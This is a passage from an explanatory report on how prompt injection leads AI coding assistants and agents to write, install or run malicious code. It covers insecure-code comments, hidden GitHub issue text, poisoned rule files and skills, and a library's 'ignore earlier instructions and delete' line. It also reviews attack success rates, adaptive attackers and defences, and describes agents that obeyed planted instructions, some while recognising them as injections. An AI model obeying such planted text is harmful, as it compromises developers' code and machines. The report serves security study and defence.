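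Developers also import a lot of code that they haven't read closely. Munir and colleagues cite research that found snippets from the forum Stack Overflow in a substantial fraction of Android apps, and other research that found more than 100,000 packages can depend on a single popular one. Before coding assistants, an attacker had to put the bad code in the snippet itself, where a scanner or reviewer might find it. Now an attacker can plant only a comment that leads the victim's assistant to write the bad code later.

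A request for insecure code is also less likely to be refused than a request for something openly harmful. Models are trained to refuse requests for malware, but honest programmers often make the mistake of writing a web page that puts a visitor's text straight into a database query. The earlier DeepSeek demonstration fits this pattern, since the model refused the direct request but followed the instruction in the comment.

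### Comments that ask for insecure code

A 2024 paper had already described this kind of attack, calling it Malicious Programming Prompts. In October 2026, Munir and colleagues tested it on ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Four were base models, trained only to continue text, and six had also been trained to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning.

Each model received 700 unfinished Python programs, all small parts of a website. Where code was missing, a comment contained an instruction to write something insecure, such as code that runs any system command a visitor enters. The programs covered ten kinds of weakness, including database injection and unsafe file access. Each model also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. In both conditions, the model was told to complete the marked parts, remove the comments and return only the code, so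 the finished program kept no trace of the attacker's text.

Five detectors then checked every program, and the researchers counted it as vulnerable if any of them reported a weakness of medium severity or worse. With vᵢ equal to 1 for a vulnerable program and 0 otherwise, a model's vulnerable-output rate over N programs is

VR = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Qwen2.5-Instruct had a rate of 84.7% in the attack condition and 3.6% in the benign one, or about 593 and 25 programs out of 700. Its increase can be expressed in two ways:

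Absolute increase = 84.7% − 3.6% = 81.1 percentage points
Relative increase = 593 / 25 ≈ 23.7 times

Across the ten models, the rate of vulnerable programs was 77.4–92.3% under attack and 1.7–5.1% on the ordinary tasks. The rate under attack was 17 to 49 times as high, but this ratio is a poor way to rank the models. Granite-4.0-H-Micro had the highest ratio because it wrote so few vulnerable programs on the ordinary tasks. Its rate under attack, 84.1%, was slightly below Qwen's.

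Instruction tuning barely helped. The base models averaged 86.5% under attack and the tuned models 84.5%. In three pairs that shared the same original training, tuning lowered the rate by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. Model size made no clear difference. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had a rate of 77.6%, and one with 3 billion had the highest rate. In a smaller test on two models, moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file made little difference, and neither model refused any task.

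The results show most directly that these models rarely object to insecure work. The researchers interpret them as evidence that models follow instructions regardless of who wrote them, but the experiment doesn't quite test that. Nothing in the context suggested that a stranger had written the marked comments, and even a model that detected this would have had the developer's permission to follow them, because the request told it to complete every one. Their compliance is still a realistic danger, since a developer could easily ask an assistant to finish everything marked "to do" in a file.

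The comparison with ordinary tasks probably also exaggerates the comment's effect. In every attack program, a visitor's input reached a risky operation, while most of the benign tasks gave Qwen little opportunity to introduce a weakness. The 3.6% figure therefore doesn't show how Qwen would have completed the same web pages with an honest comment. The Copilot study mentioned earlier used security-relevant tasks and found weaknesses in roughly 40% of completions with no attacker present. If Qwen's baseline on the attack programs were that high, the comment would have roughly doubled the rate instead of multiplying it by 24. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this calculation is only an illustration.

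The results also depend heavily on the detectors, one of which looked for patterns that might overlap with the weaknesses the comments had requested. When the researchers left it out, the rate under attack fell to about 62–79% for eight models and 46–54% for the other two, still far above the 2–5% on ordinary tasks.

The study included no closed models, so it left out the systems most developers use and those with the most safety training. It also tested the models outside a coding product, which might add its own instructions or filter suggestions.

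### Checking the code after the model writes it

A company could try to catch these weaknesses by scanning each answer before the developer sees it. Munir and colleagues tested three checks on the vulnerable programs from all ten models, scoring each check against the combined result of the other detectors.

| Check | Vulnerable programs it flagged | Vulnerable programs it missed |
|---|---:|---:|
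| Bandit, a standard scanner for Python | 20.7% | 79.3% |
| A check that traces visitors' input to risky operations | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3, a small language model acting as judge | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 74.5% | 25.5% |

The best single check missed about a third of the vulnerable programs, and all three together still missed a quarter. These figures measure agreement between detectors rather than accuracy, because no human judged which programs were really vulnerable. False alarms were probably uncommon, since the full set of detectors flagged at most 5.1% of any model's ordinary programs. However, those programs contained little that a detector would find suspicious.

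Phi-3 is small and fairly old, so a current model might well do better as a judge. The two conventional scanners will probably remain weak against this attack because they recognise only the patterns their rules describe.

### Demonstrations on working assistants

Several security teams have made commercial assistants write or run hostile code, though they report no success rates. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated a developer who had collected posts from X and wanted a program to analyse them. The developer attached a sample of the posts to a request in an unnamed coding assistant. One post contained an instruction disguised as an error message.

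The assistant wrote a normal-looking analysis program, with charts and post counts, and added a function that appeared to fetch more data but contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever command the server returned. The planted text included an instruction to find a natural excuse for the backdoor, so the attacker didn't need to know what the program was for or which programming language the developer used.

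The way such assistants handle attachments may have helped. Unit 42 explains that an attached file typically reaches the model as a separate message before the developer's request. That message has the same role as the developer's own words, and so the same authority.

The user in this simulation still had to run the program. Many users would do so straight away to check the charts, which would also run the backdoor. A reviewer could find the backdoor by reading the code, but its name and apparent purpose fit the task.

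*Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an August 2025 attack on GitHub's Copilot coding agent. A project's maintainers can assign an issue to this agent, which writes the code and proposes it as a pull request, a set of changes for them to approve. Anyone can open an issue on a public project. Trail of Bits created a small web application and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French translations.

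The issue also contained text that GitHub's website did not display but Copilot received. This hidden text imitated a previous conversation in which the user gave extra requirements and the assistant accepted them, much like the forged turns in the experiments described earlier. Trail of Bits included the assistant's acceptance to make a later refusal less likely. The text included instructions for Copilot to run a script, presented as a security measure, and not to mention it.

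Copilot added the translations and ran the script, which changed the project's lock file. A lock file records the exact version and download address of every package a project uses. The changed file kept the name of a real package but pointed to a copy with a backdoor. Programmers seldom read lock files closely, and a change to this one would look normal because the project had a new translation package. If the maintainers approved the pull request and put the new version online, the attacker could send commands to their server.

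A firewall let Copilot contact only approved sites. These included the site where GitHub hosts files from public projects, so Trail of Bits put its script there. As with the shared-chat lures, anyone could publish material on a trusted domain.

Trail of Bits attacked its own project, so no independent maintainer had to assign the issue or approve the change. But the demonstration shows that one hidden message could lead a commercial agent to produce a plausible pull request. The attack also resembles planting a malicious snippet in a chatbot answer more closely than most attacks on agents do, because Copilot included the hostile change in the code it offered for approval.

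A newer demonstration left the hostile code out of the project. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a test by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, on agents such as Claude Code. The project had ordinary setup instructions and a package that was designed to fail when first used. The error message gave a setup command as the fix. When the agent ran the command, it fetched instructions from the attacker and gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. A scanner that examined only the project's files would have found nothing malicious. Like many developers, the agent responded to a failed installation by trying the fix in the error message.

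### Rule files that replace a package

Coding agents also automatically load rule files, which give them standing instructions for a project, such as how to format code or run tests. Good rule files take time to write, so developers share them on GitHub and in online marketplaces.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer downloads a poisoned rule file. The researchers added instructions for the agent to replace a popular Python package, such as pandas or numpy, with one the attacker controlled. The replacement worked like the original but also printed a harmless message to show that it had run. The researchers kept the packages on a private server, and the agent had to install them itself.

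A plain, hand-written instruction did poorly, probably because long rule files and the agent's other instructions diluted it. The researchers therefore had a language model draft the instruction, diagnose why a draft failed and rewrite it over 20 rounds. They scored the drafts on practice tasks with a simulated agent and kept the best ones.

They reported two success rates:

Naming rate = tasks where the code imports the hostile package / tasks where it normally imports the real one
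Running rate = tasks where the code also runs and uses the hostile package / tasks where the normal code imports the real one and runs

In the main test, on five open models in a coding tool called OpenHands, the average naming rate was 79.3% and the average running rate was 67.7%. The best-known type of hand-written attack reached 15.0% and 11.4%. The main test favoured the attacker because the researchers optimised the text on the same tool and model they attacked. For the other tests below, they prepared the text on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B, then used it on a different model and, in most cases, a different tool. The figures are averages over five packages.

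| Tool and model | Code names the hostile package | Code also runs it |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenHands, five open models (main test) | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 84.2% | 82.9% |

The two rates differ widely in OpenCode but hardly at all in Claude Code and Cursor, so counting only names could overstate the danger in some tools. The running rate may understate the danger, however, because it counts only programs that finish successfully, and a real hostile package could do its damage during installation, before the program crashes.

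Claude Code resisted the attack best, partly because the malicious package happened not to be installed. The researchers examined its work on all 87 tasks that involved numpy and found that the attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of those, Claude Code restated the planted rule and followed it. In three, it recognised a prompt injection but complied anyway, apparently because it treated the rule file as so authoritative. In the 60 tasks where the attack failed, Claude Code refused out of suspicion 16 times and used numpy without mentioning the rule 11 times. In the other 33, it wrote the malicious import but went back to numpy when it found that the package wasn't installed. If it had installed the package instead, the attack's success rate could have been as high as 69%.

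In OpenHands, more capable models were more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow rule files more faithfully, which is normally what developers want. Because the developer installed the file, the model can identify the source of the instruction correctly and still do harm by obeying it, as with the custom GPTs described earlier.

The attack was much weaker on larger jobs. When agents reorganised existing projects across several files, the naming rate was 18.6% and the running rate 16.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the planted text made up a smaller part of the context. The existing files also imported the real packages, which may have discouraged a switch. This test had only 43 tasks, so the rates are rough, but it resembles everyday programming more closely than writing a new file from a short description. The agents in all these tests ran without asking for confirmation,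 so a developer could not stop an installation.

Prompt injection detectors had trouble telling poisoned rule files from clean ones, because a harmless rule file also consists of instructions to a model. In a test on 100 clean and 100 poisoned files, one detector missed every attack. The detector that missed the fewest attacks still missed 20% of them, and it also flagged 34% of the clean files.

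### Skills with poisoned advice or examples

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a particular type of job, often with example code and scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Developers can download skills made by strangers. Two studies in 2026 poisoned skills in different ways and measured different outcomes.

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) changed skills to get five open models to recommend an invented alternative to `requests`, a popular Python package for fetching web pages. They counted an attack as successful if the hostile package's name appeared in an import, an installation command or a list of required packages. The success rate ranged from 21% to 100%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Nobody installed or ran the package, so these figures are comparable with the naming rate in the rule-file study, not the running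 rate.

For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direct recommendation in the skill succeeded in 87.5% of answers on one set of questions written by a language model, and optimising the text raised this to 100%. On programming questions from Stack Overflow, the optimised text succeeded only 62–64% of the time. The model-written questions may have suited the attack better.

The researchers also tried a misspelling of `requests` as the hostile name. With a direct recommendation, the models used it in at most 14% of answers, probably because they corrected the spelling. The optimised skill raised this to 61–100%. Correcting names therefore protects models less than the earlier results on poisoned documentation suggested, at least when the attacker can write a skill instead of a web page.

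Liu and colleagues present the attack as a subtle edit that preserves a skill's apparent purpose. For the main results, however, they rewarded the optimiser only for getting the package into the answer, not for stealth, and allowed the text to name the package openly. These rates show how far a skill can influence a model, but a version designed to escape a careful reader's notice might succeed less often.

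Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, put the malicious step in a skill's example code and settings templates instead of telling the agent to run it. An agent often treats these examples as the correct way to do a job, so it may copy the malicious step and run it. The researchers wrote 81 poisoned skills by hand and used a language model to expand them to 1,070. They then asked agents to process a file with each skill, in eight combinations of tool and model.

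| Tool | Model | Wrote the malicious code but didn't run it | Ran it | Technical errors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
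| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's main range of 11.6–33.5% combines code that agents only wrote with code they ran. A developer still has a chance to notice the problem in code that hasn't been run.

Results depended on both the model and the tool. Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.7 were almost equally safe in Claude Code, but GLM ran eleven times as many of the samples in OpenHands. Claude Code adds permission checks and limits file access, while OpenHands relied mainly on the model to avoid unsafe actions. The two tools also differ in other ways, so those protections may not account for the whole change.

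Qu and colleagues argue that the tool hardly matters when the model is strongly trained. As evidence, they report that Sonnet ran only five samples in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. But Sonnet ran 115 samples in OpenHands and 25 in Claude Code, so it must have written out most of the additional samples in Claude Code without running them. The tool rarely led Sonnet to run code it had otherwise refused, but it greatly affected whether malicious code was run or only displayed.

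The error rates make the results for two of the combinations hard to interpret. The researchers counted failed runs as unsuccessful attacks, although the failures came from problems like timeouts, not resistance. Among the runs that finished, GPT-5.4 in Codex ran about 10% of the samples, compared with 3.8% when failed runs are included, and MiniMax in OpenHands ran about 72%, compared with 25.5%. The higher figures could also be misleading if errors were more common with certain kinds of sample.

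The researchers also gave Sonnet in Claude Code the malicious steps as direct orders. It ran none of them, compared with 25 of the 1,070 disguised examples. This agrees with the search experiments described earlier, in which pages without orders worked better than pages with them, although the difference here is only 2.3 percentage points.

Only one sample, a nine-line script, ran with all three models in Claude Code. It changed the settings of pip, Python's package installer, so that pip would also look for packages on the attacker's server. The agents treated this as a normal part of setting up a computer for programming. The script itself installed nothing hostile, but the setting would remain after the session, so a later request for a harmless package might fetch the attacker's version.

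These tests began with the poisoned skill already in the context. A real attacker would have to get a developer to install the skill and the agent to select it for a task. A scanner for skills flagged 90.7% of the samples, so a marketplace that used one could stop many of them before developers installed them. The researchers reported four weaknesses to the tools' makers, who confirmed them. OpenHands responded by adding a warning that marks project material as untrusted, and the three attacks that had worked on it then failed.

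### A library that told agents to delete code

Johannes Link maintains jqwik, a library that Java programmers use to test their code. In version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026, he added a line with instructions to ignore earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The library printed this line on every test run. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link explains that he opposes generative AI and wanted to irritate people who used jqwik with coding agents.

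*protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that jqwik printed the line and then sent a control code that erased it from the screen, so a developer watching a terminal would not see it. The line remained in output that a program captured instead of displaying, including the test results that a coding agent reads. A user noticed it two days later in an automatic update and checked that the published program matched its source code.

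Accounts disagree about how openly Link acted. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* quotes a report by the technology site Ars Technica that calls the change undocumented. Link says that he never hid it, and that the release notes and user guide warned people not to use the library with agents. Both could be partly right. Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that Link updated the documentation after the discovery to explain the line and how jqwik concealed it. He had therefore probably discouraged people from using agents but not said what would happen if they did.

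The best-documented reaction is a refusal. Ramon Batllet, the Java developer who raised the problem on GitHub, reported that Claude identified the instruction and ignored it. He objected that a less robust agent might have obeyed and destroyed its user's work. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, which relays a report from the technology site The Register, says several agents followed the instruction and deleted important files. It names no agent or affected project, so this is weak evidence of damage. Playtech also reports that a later version of jqwik dropped the deletion order and only told agents not to use the library.

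Link wasn't trying to plant a malicious snippet, but someone else could use the same channel to do it. A coding agent usually runs the tests after writing code and uses the results to decide what to change. A line in those results could recommend a hostile package as the fix for a failing test, which would look much more like ordinary test output than an order to delete everything would. The attacker would need control of a library the project already used, but not of anything the developer had pasted or attached.

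Link's instruction was probably easy to recognise because it was blunt. Researchers at the AI Now Institute later got agents running Claude and GPT-5.5 to execute an attacker's program by recommending it as a routine security check in a project's introductory file, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026).

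## How reliable the injections are

Published success rates for prompt injection range from almost zero to over 90%, sometimes for the same model. In recent tests, a single ready-made injection usually succeeded at most 5% of the time against the leading companies' newest models. But an attacker who had practised on the same coding tasks succeeded against several of those models more than half the time. The small open models in the code-comment experiment wrote insecure code most of the time even when the attacker hadn't practised.

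### Why the rates cannot be compared as they stand

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. In one test in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only had to make a model print a specified phrase. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the commands that coding assistants actually ran. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a 98.2% success rate for planting entries in an agent's memory, but an entry does no harm until a later answer draws on it.

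Tests also differ in how much access they give the attacker. In the most generous, the attacker can inspect the model's internal calculations and work out which changes in wording would make it more likely to follow the injected instructions. In the strictest, the attacker sees only the model's answers, roughly as someone attacking a commercial chatbot would. The number of attempts allowed ranges from one to several hundred.

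Many tests begin with the hostile text already in front of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose environments for its browser tests in which the model would always encounter the attack.

The same benchmark can produce different results for the same model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July figures for Claude Opus 5, when attackers could succeed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. By September, the figure was 4.8%. Between those dates, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported set, and the tests began passing some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do.

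The same models can also rank differently on two benchmarks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own August results for indirect injection. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol was the least robust of the three on that test but the most robust of the GPT-5.6 family on the benchmark that Anthropic used, where an attacker with 15 attempts still beat it 20.0% of the time.

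### Results for leading models

The benchmark in Anthropic's cards comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It has 37 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public contests, choosing ones that had worked on several models, and ran them on newer models. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once.

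| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models. Most of the rest had failure rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen (4.1% after 15 attempts). Its failure rate was 0.3% in coding, and it had no failures in ordinary tool use.

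Some suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic published this comparison and its models did best. But Gray Swan ran the tests, and it tested Claude without Anthropic's special protections against injection, while other companies' public versions may have had theirs switched on. A larger concern is that the comparison tests new models against old attacks. Anthropic excludes any model that contestants had targeted directly, because people tailor attacks to the model they are attacking and such models tend to score worse. Someone attacking Fable 5.1 today would also tailor the attack.

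*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, nearly 600 per person. No model resisted every attack. Contestants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. This resembles planting code more closely than most tests of agents do, because a malicious snippet works best in an answer that looks normal. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI co-wrote the research paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan released the results in March 2026, and several companies have since replaced models that were tested.

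In OpenAI's newest reported figures, from October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The 2.87% of indirect injections that it failed to resist is the figure that matters for planted code, because the attacker is usually a third party. That is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, if OpenAI used the same test. These rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat complained that OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, didn't separate injection results by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts.

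Results for two later Claude models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, came close to the largest models against attackers who adapt, but did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark.

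None of these figures measures how often a chatbot's answers contain malicious code. Even in the coding scenarios, success means that an agent followed a planted instruction while it worked on code. An agent that copied out a secret file could count as a success without having written any malicious code.

The 2026 studies that did plant package names in leading companies' models often found much higher rates, such as 74.0% for GPT-5.5 with a poisoned rule file. However, Claude Opus never used the fake package from poisoned documentation.

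In these studies, though, the researchers supplied the poisoned text themselves. No one has measured how often the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini give an ordinary user a planted snippet. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as planting a package preference in a chatbot's saved memory.

### Attackers who adapt

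A fixed attack is a text written in advance and used unchanged. An adaptive attacker watches how the target responds and rewrites the text until it works. Companies and researchers like fixed attacks because they take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, but a defence tuned to a particular list of attacks may stop only those.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Most of the attackers were programs that proposed a batch of hostile texts, scored the target's responses, kept the best texts and used them to make the next batch. Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

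Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive program succeeded over 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's action as a check that the model had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the request did not prevent this, because the model treated the check as part of the task. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with the ready-made attacks to 96% with the adaptive program.

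Against a defence called MELON, the program succeeded 76% of the time even when it was told nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had full details. On a selection of the tasks, the human contestants collectively found a working attack for every task, while the program found one for 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and some of the attack programs received a detector's rating of how suspicious each draft was. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how many resources it would take, and they warn against comparing the success rates for different defences. Their tests covered jailbreaks, changed tasks and unauthorised actions, on models that are now old. The results do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence is safe.

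Later work mostly cites the study without repeating it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and put the success rate of adaptive attacks above 85%, but they ran no experiments. Their table of results from Nasr and colleagues doesn't match the original. It gives 89% for one detector where the original has 71%, and 78% for another where the original has over 90%. It also includes two defences that are not among the original's 12.

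A test in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 comes closest to a replication on current models. The card cites Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on fixed attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade, a program that learns to write injections, on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for models with written reasoning switched on. The last two columns show results with Anthropic's probes added, which check material from tools for signs of injection before the model acts on it.

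| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios beaten at least once, with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5 against the earlier attacker but slightly less safe against the stronger one. On the same scenarios, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 34 times as often as the earlier one. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, was the most resistant without the probes, so paying for a more capable model doesn't guarantee more resistance.

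The figure for Fable 5.1 includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible dangerous hacking. That happened to about 64% of the requests in the test against the stronger attacker, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. That result may overstate its resistance, because the filter may have diverted the most effective attacks to the older model. Users still receive the older model's answers, including the compromised ones.

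Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and says that real attackers usually lack its advantages, because they don't know exactly how the victim has set up the assistant and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for an attack on a company's private system but less convincing for popular coding tools, since an attacker can buy the same tool, copy a public project and practise without the victim seeing the failed attempts. The attacker would still have to guess what the developer will ask for.

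Browser agents have done better. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In September's 110 browser scenarios, again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with Anthropic's full protections, and 2.09% of attempts succeeded without them. But the attackers had developed these injections on an older model, Opus 4.7, and had ten attempts per scenario, so the browser tests were gentler than the coding tests and don't show that browsing is inherently safer.

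### Fifty tries at 2%

A low rate can still leave an attacker with good prospects if they can keep trying. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success and no try affects any other. The chance that all 50 tries fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

In practice, repeated injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and over 99% for 100.

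The main reason is probably that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If nine out of ten tasks are impossible to attack and attacks on the tenth succeed 20% of the time, the average success rate is 2% per try. With 50 tries on each task, the attacker will almost certainly succeed on the tenth task and never on the others. That is a success rate of about 10% of tasks, instead of the 64% expected if every task had a 2% chance per try. Successes were clustered this way in Anthropic's computer-use test, where five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios.

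An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula, because later tries are more likely to succeed than the first. People in contests do this by reading the model's response and changing their approach. But each failure may also alert the company that runs the model, which could then block the account or the text.

An attacker who plants a snippet on a web page usually has to settle on one text, but gets another try with every person whose assistant reads it. If the text has a 2% chance of working on each person, it will work on one person in 50 on average, whether or not the tries are independent. The total is much less predictable when they aren't. If all 50 people use the same model and ask similar questions, the text may fail for everyone or work for many of them at once.

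### From a laboratory rate to a person harmed

For a poisoned page that recommends a malicious package, the chain of conditions that leads to harm is

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(recommended | retrieved) × P(installed | recommended)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot retrieves the page for 2% of relevant questions and recommends the package in 60% of the answers based on it, and that a quarter of the people who get that advice install it. The chance of harm per relevant question is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.3%, although a laboratory test of the model would show 60%.

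An infection rate of 0.3% might satisfy an attacker, since 100,000 questions would lead to 300 infected computers and the attacker would only have to write one page. If a better model recommended the package only 3% of the time, the number would fall to 15. If an agent installed packages without asking, the original 300 would rise to 1,200.

Multiplying success rates from unrelated studies can mislead, because the chance of success at each step depends on the step before it. A page that looks like official documentation may be more likely to be retrieved, to influence the model's answer and to satisfy a user who checks the source. If the same pages tend to succeed at all three steps, multiplying the average rates will underestimate how often the whole attack works.

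The evidence for the first step is patchy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from the largest public collections. Some of those problems were probably mistakes, and the scan didn't measure how many developers installed the affected skills. Still, the result suggests that a developer who downloads skills freely has a fair chance of getting a dangerous one.

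The last step, in which a user runs the planted code, is the least certain. None of the experiments described so far gave a planted snippet to ordinary users and counted how many ran it, and the traffic figures for the shared-chat campaigns don't include such a count either. Based on the user studies that Munir and colleagues cite, developers probably accept many weaknesses they fail to notice, but those studies don't show how often people install an unfamiliar package or run a strange command.

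Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that users of an ordinary chatbot can read an answer and reject it. Coding agents increasingly remove that opportunity. In the researchers' tests of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with models from 2025, 314 malicious instructions in poisoned rule files succeeded at rates from 41% to 84%. These rates are a much closer measure of harm than results from tests that only check the model's answer, because the assistant ran the commands.

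A classifier now makes some of the decisions that developers used to make. Anthropic's card describes auto mode, in which the classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, as the default permission setting in Claude Code. This may well be safer than asking a tired programmer to approve every command, but that depends on how often the classifier misses an attack. Approval prompts have also failed for reasons other than inattention. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned settings file run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the project.

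Turning off an agent's access to the command line doesn't fully restore the user's control. According to the same researchers, an attack can still make the agent put the malicious commands into the program it is writing. The developer then runs them by starting the program, as they would have done anyway.

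## What defences stop and what they miss

A defence can stop an attack by removing any one of the four conditions for harm. It can keep hostile text away from the reader or the model, stop the model from acting on it, catch the harmful code in the answer, or stop the user from running it. Improving the reader's own model does not help against a shared-chat lure, which only the page's host, the company that sold the advertisement and the reader can stop.

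### Shared pages and their advertisements

In the campaigns described earlier, companies mostly acted after someone reported a lure. They removed pages, banned accounts and suspended advertisers. ChatGPT's shared chats and Claude's artifacts already carried small notices. Trend Micro says Anthropic was also adding protections to its sharing feature, but gives no details.

Semon, of Huntress, suggested adding a warning about commands. A label might help more if it stated plainly that whoever shared the chat may have written all of it. Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and draw visitors through paid ads. Scanning for commands alone would also flag many honest chats about programming. Few people pay to advertise a conversation, so requiring both signs should block little legitimate sharing, but it would miss lures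 that people find through ordinary search results.

A scan of the conversation's text might also miss something like the fake outage notice, which ChatGPT displayed as a working web page. A chatbot company could show shared code as plain text until the reader chooses to run it. Readers would then have first seen the notice as HTML code, though sharing small apps for legitimate reasons would be less convenient.

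Trend Micro also wants Google to check advertisers more strictly when their ads lead to shared chats. This would make disposable accounts harder to use, but it would do less against hijacked accounts like the nutrition company's, because those belong to real businesses.

### Checking the conversation's history and sources

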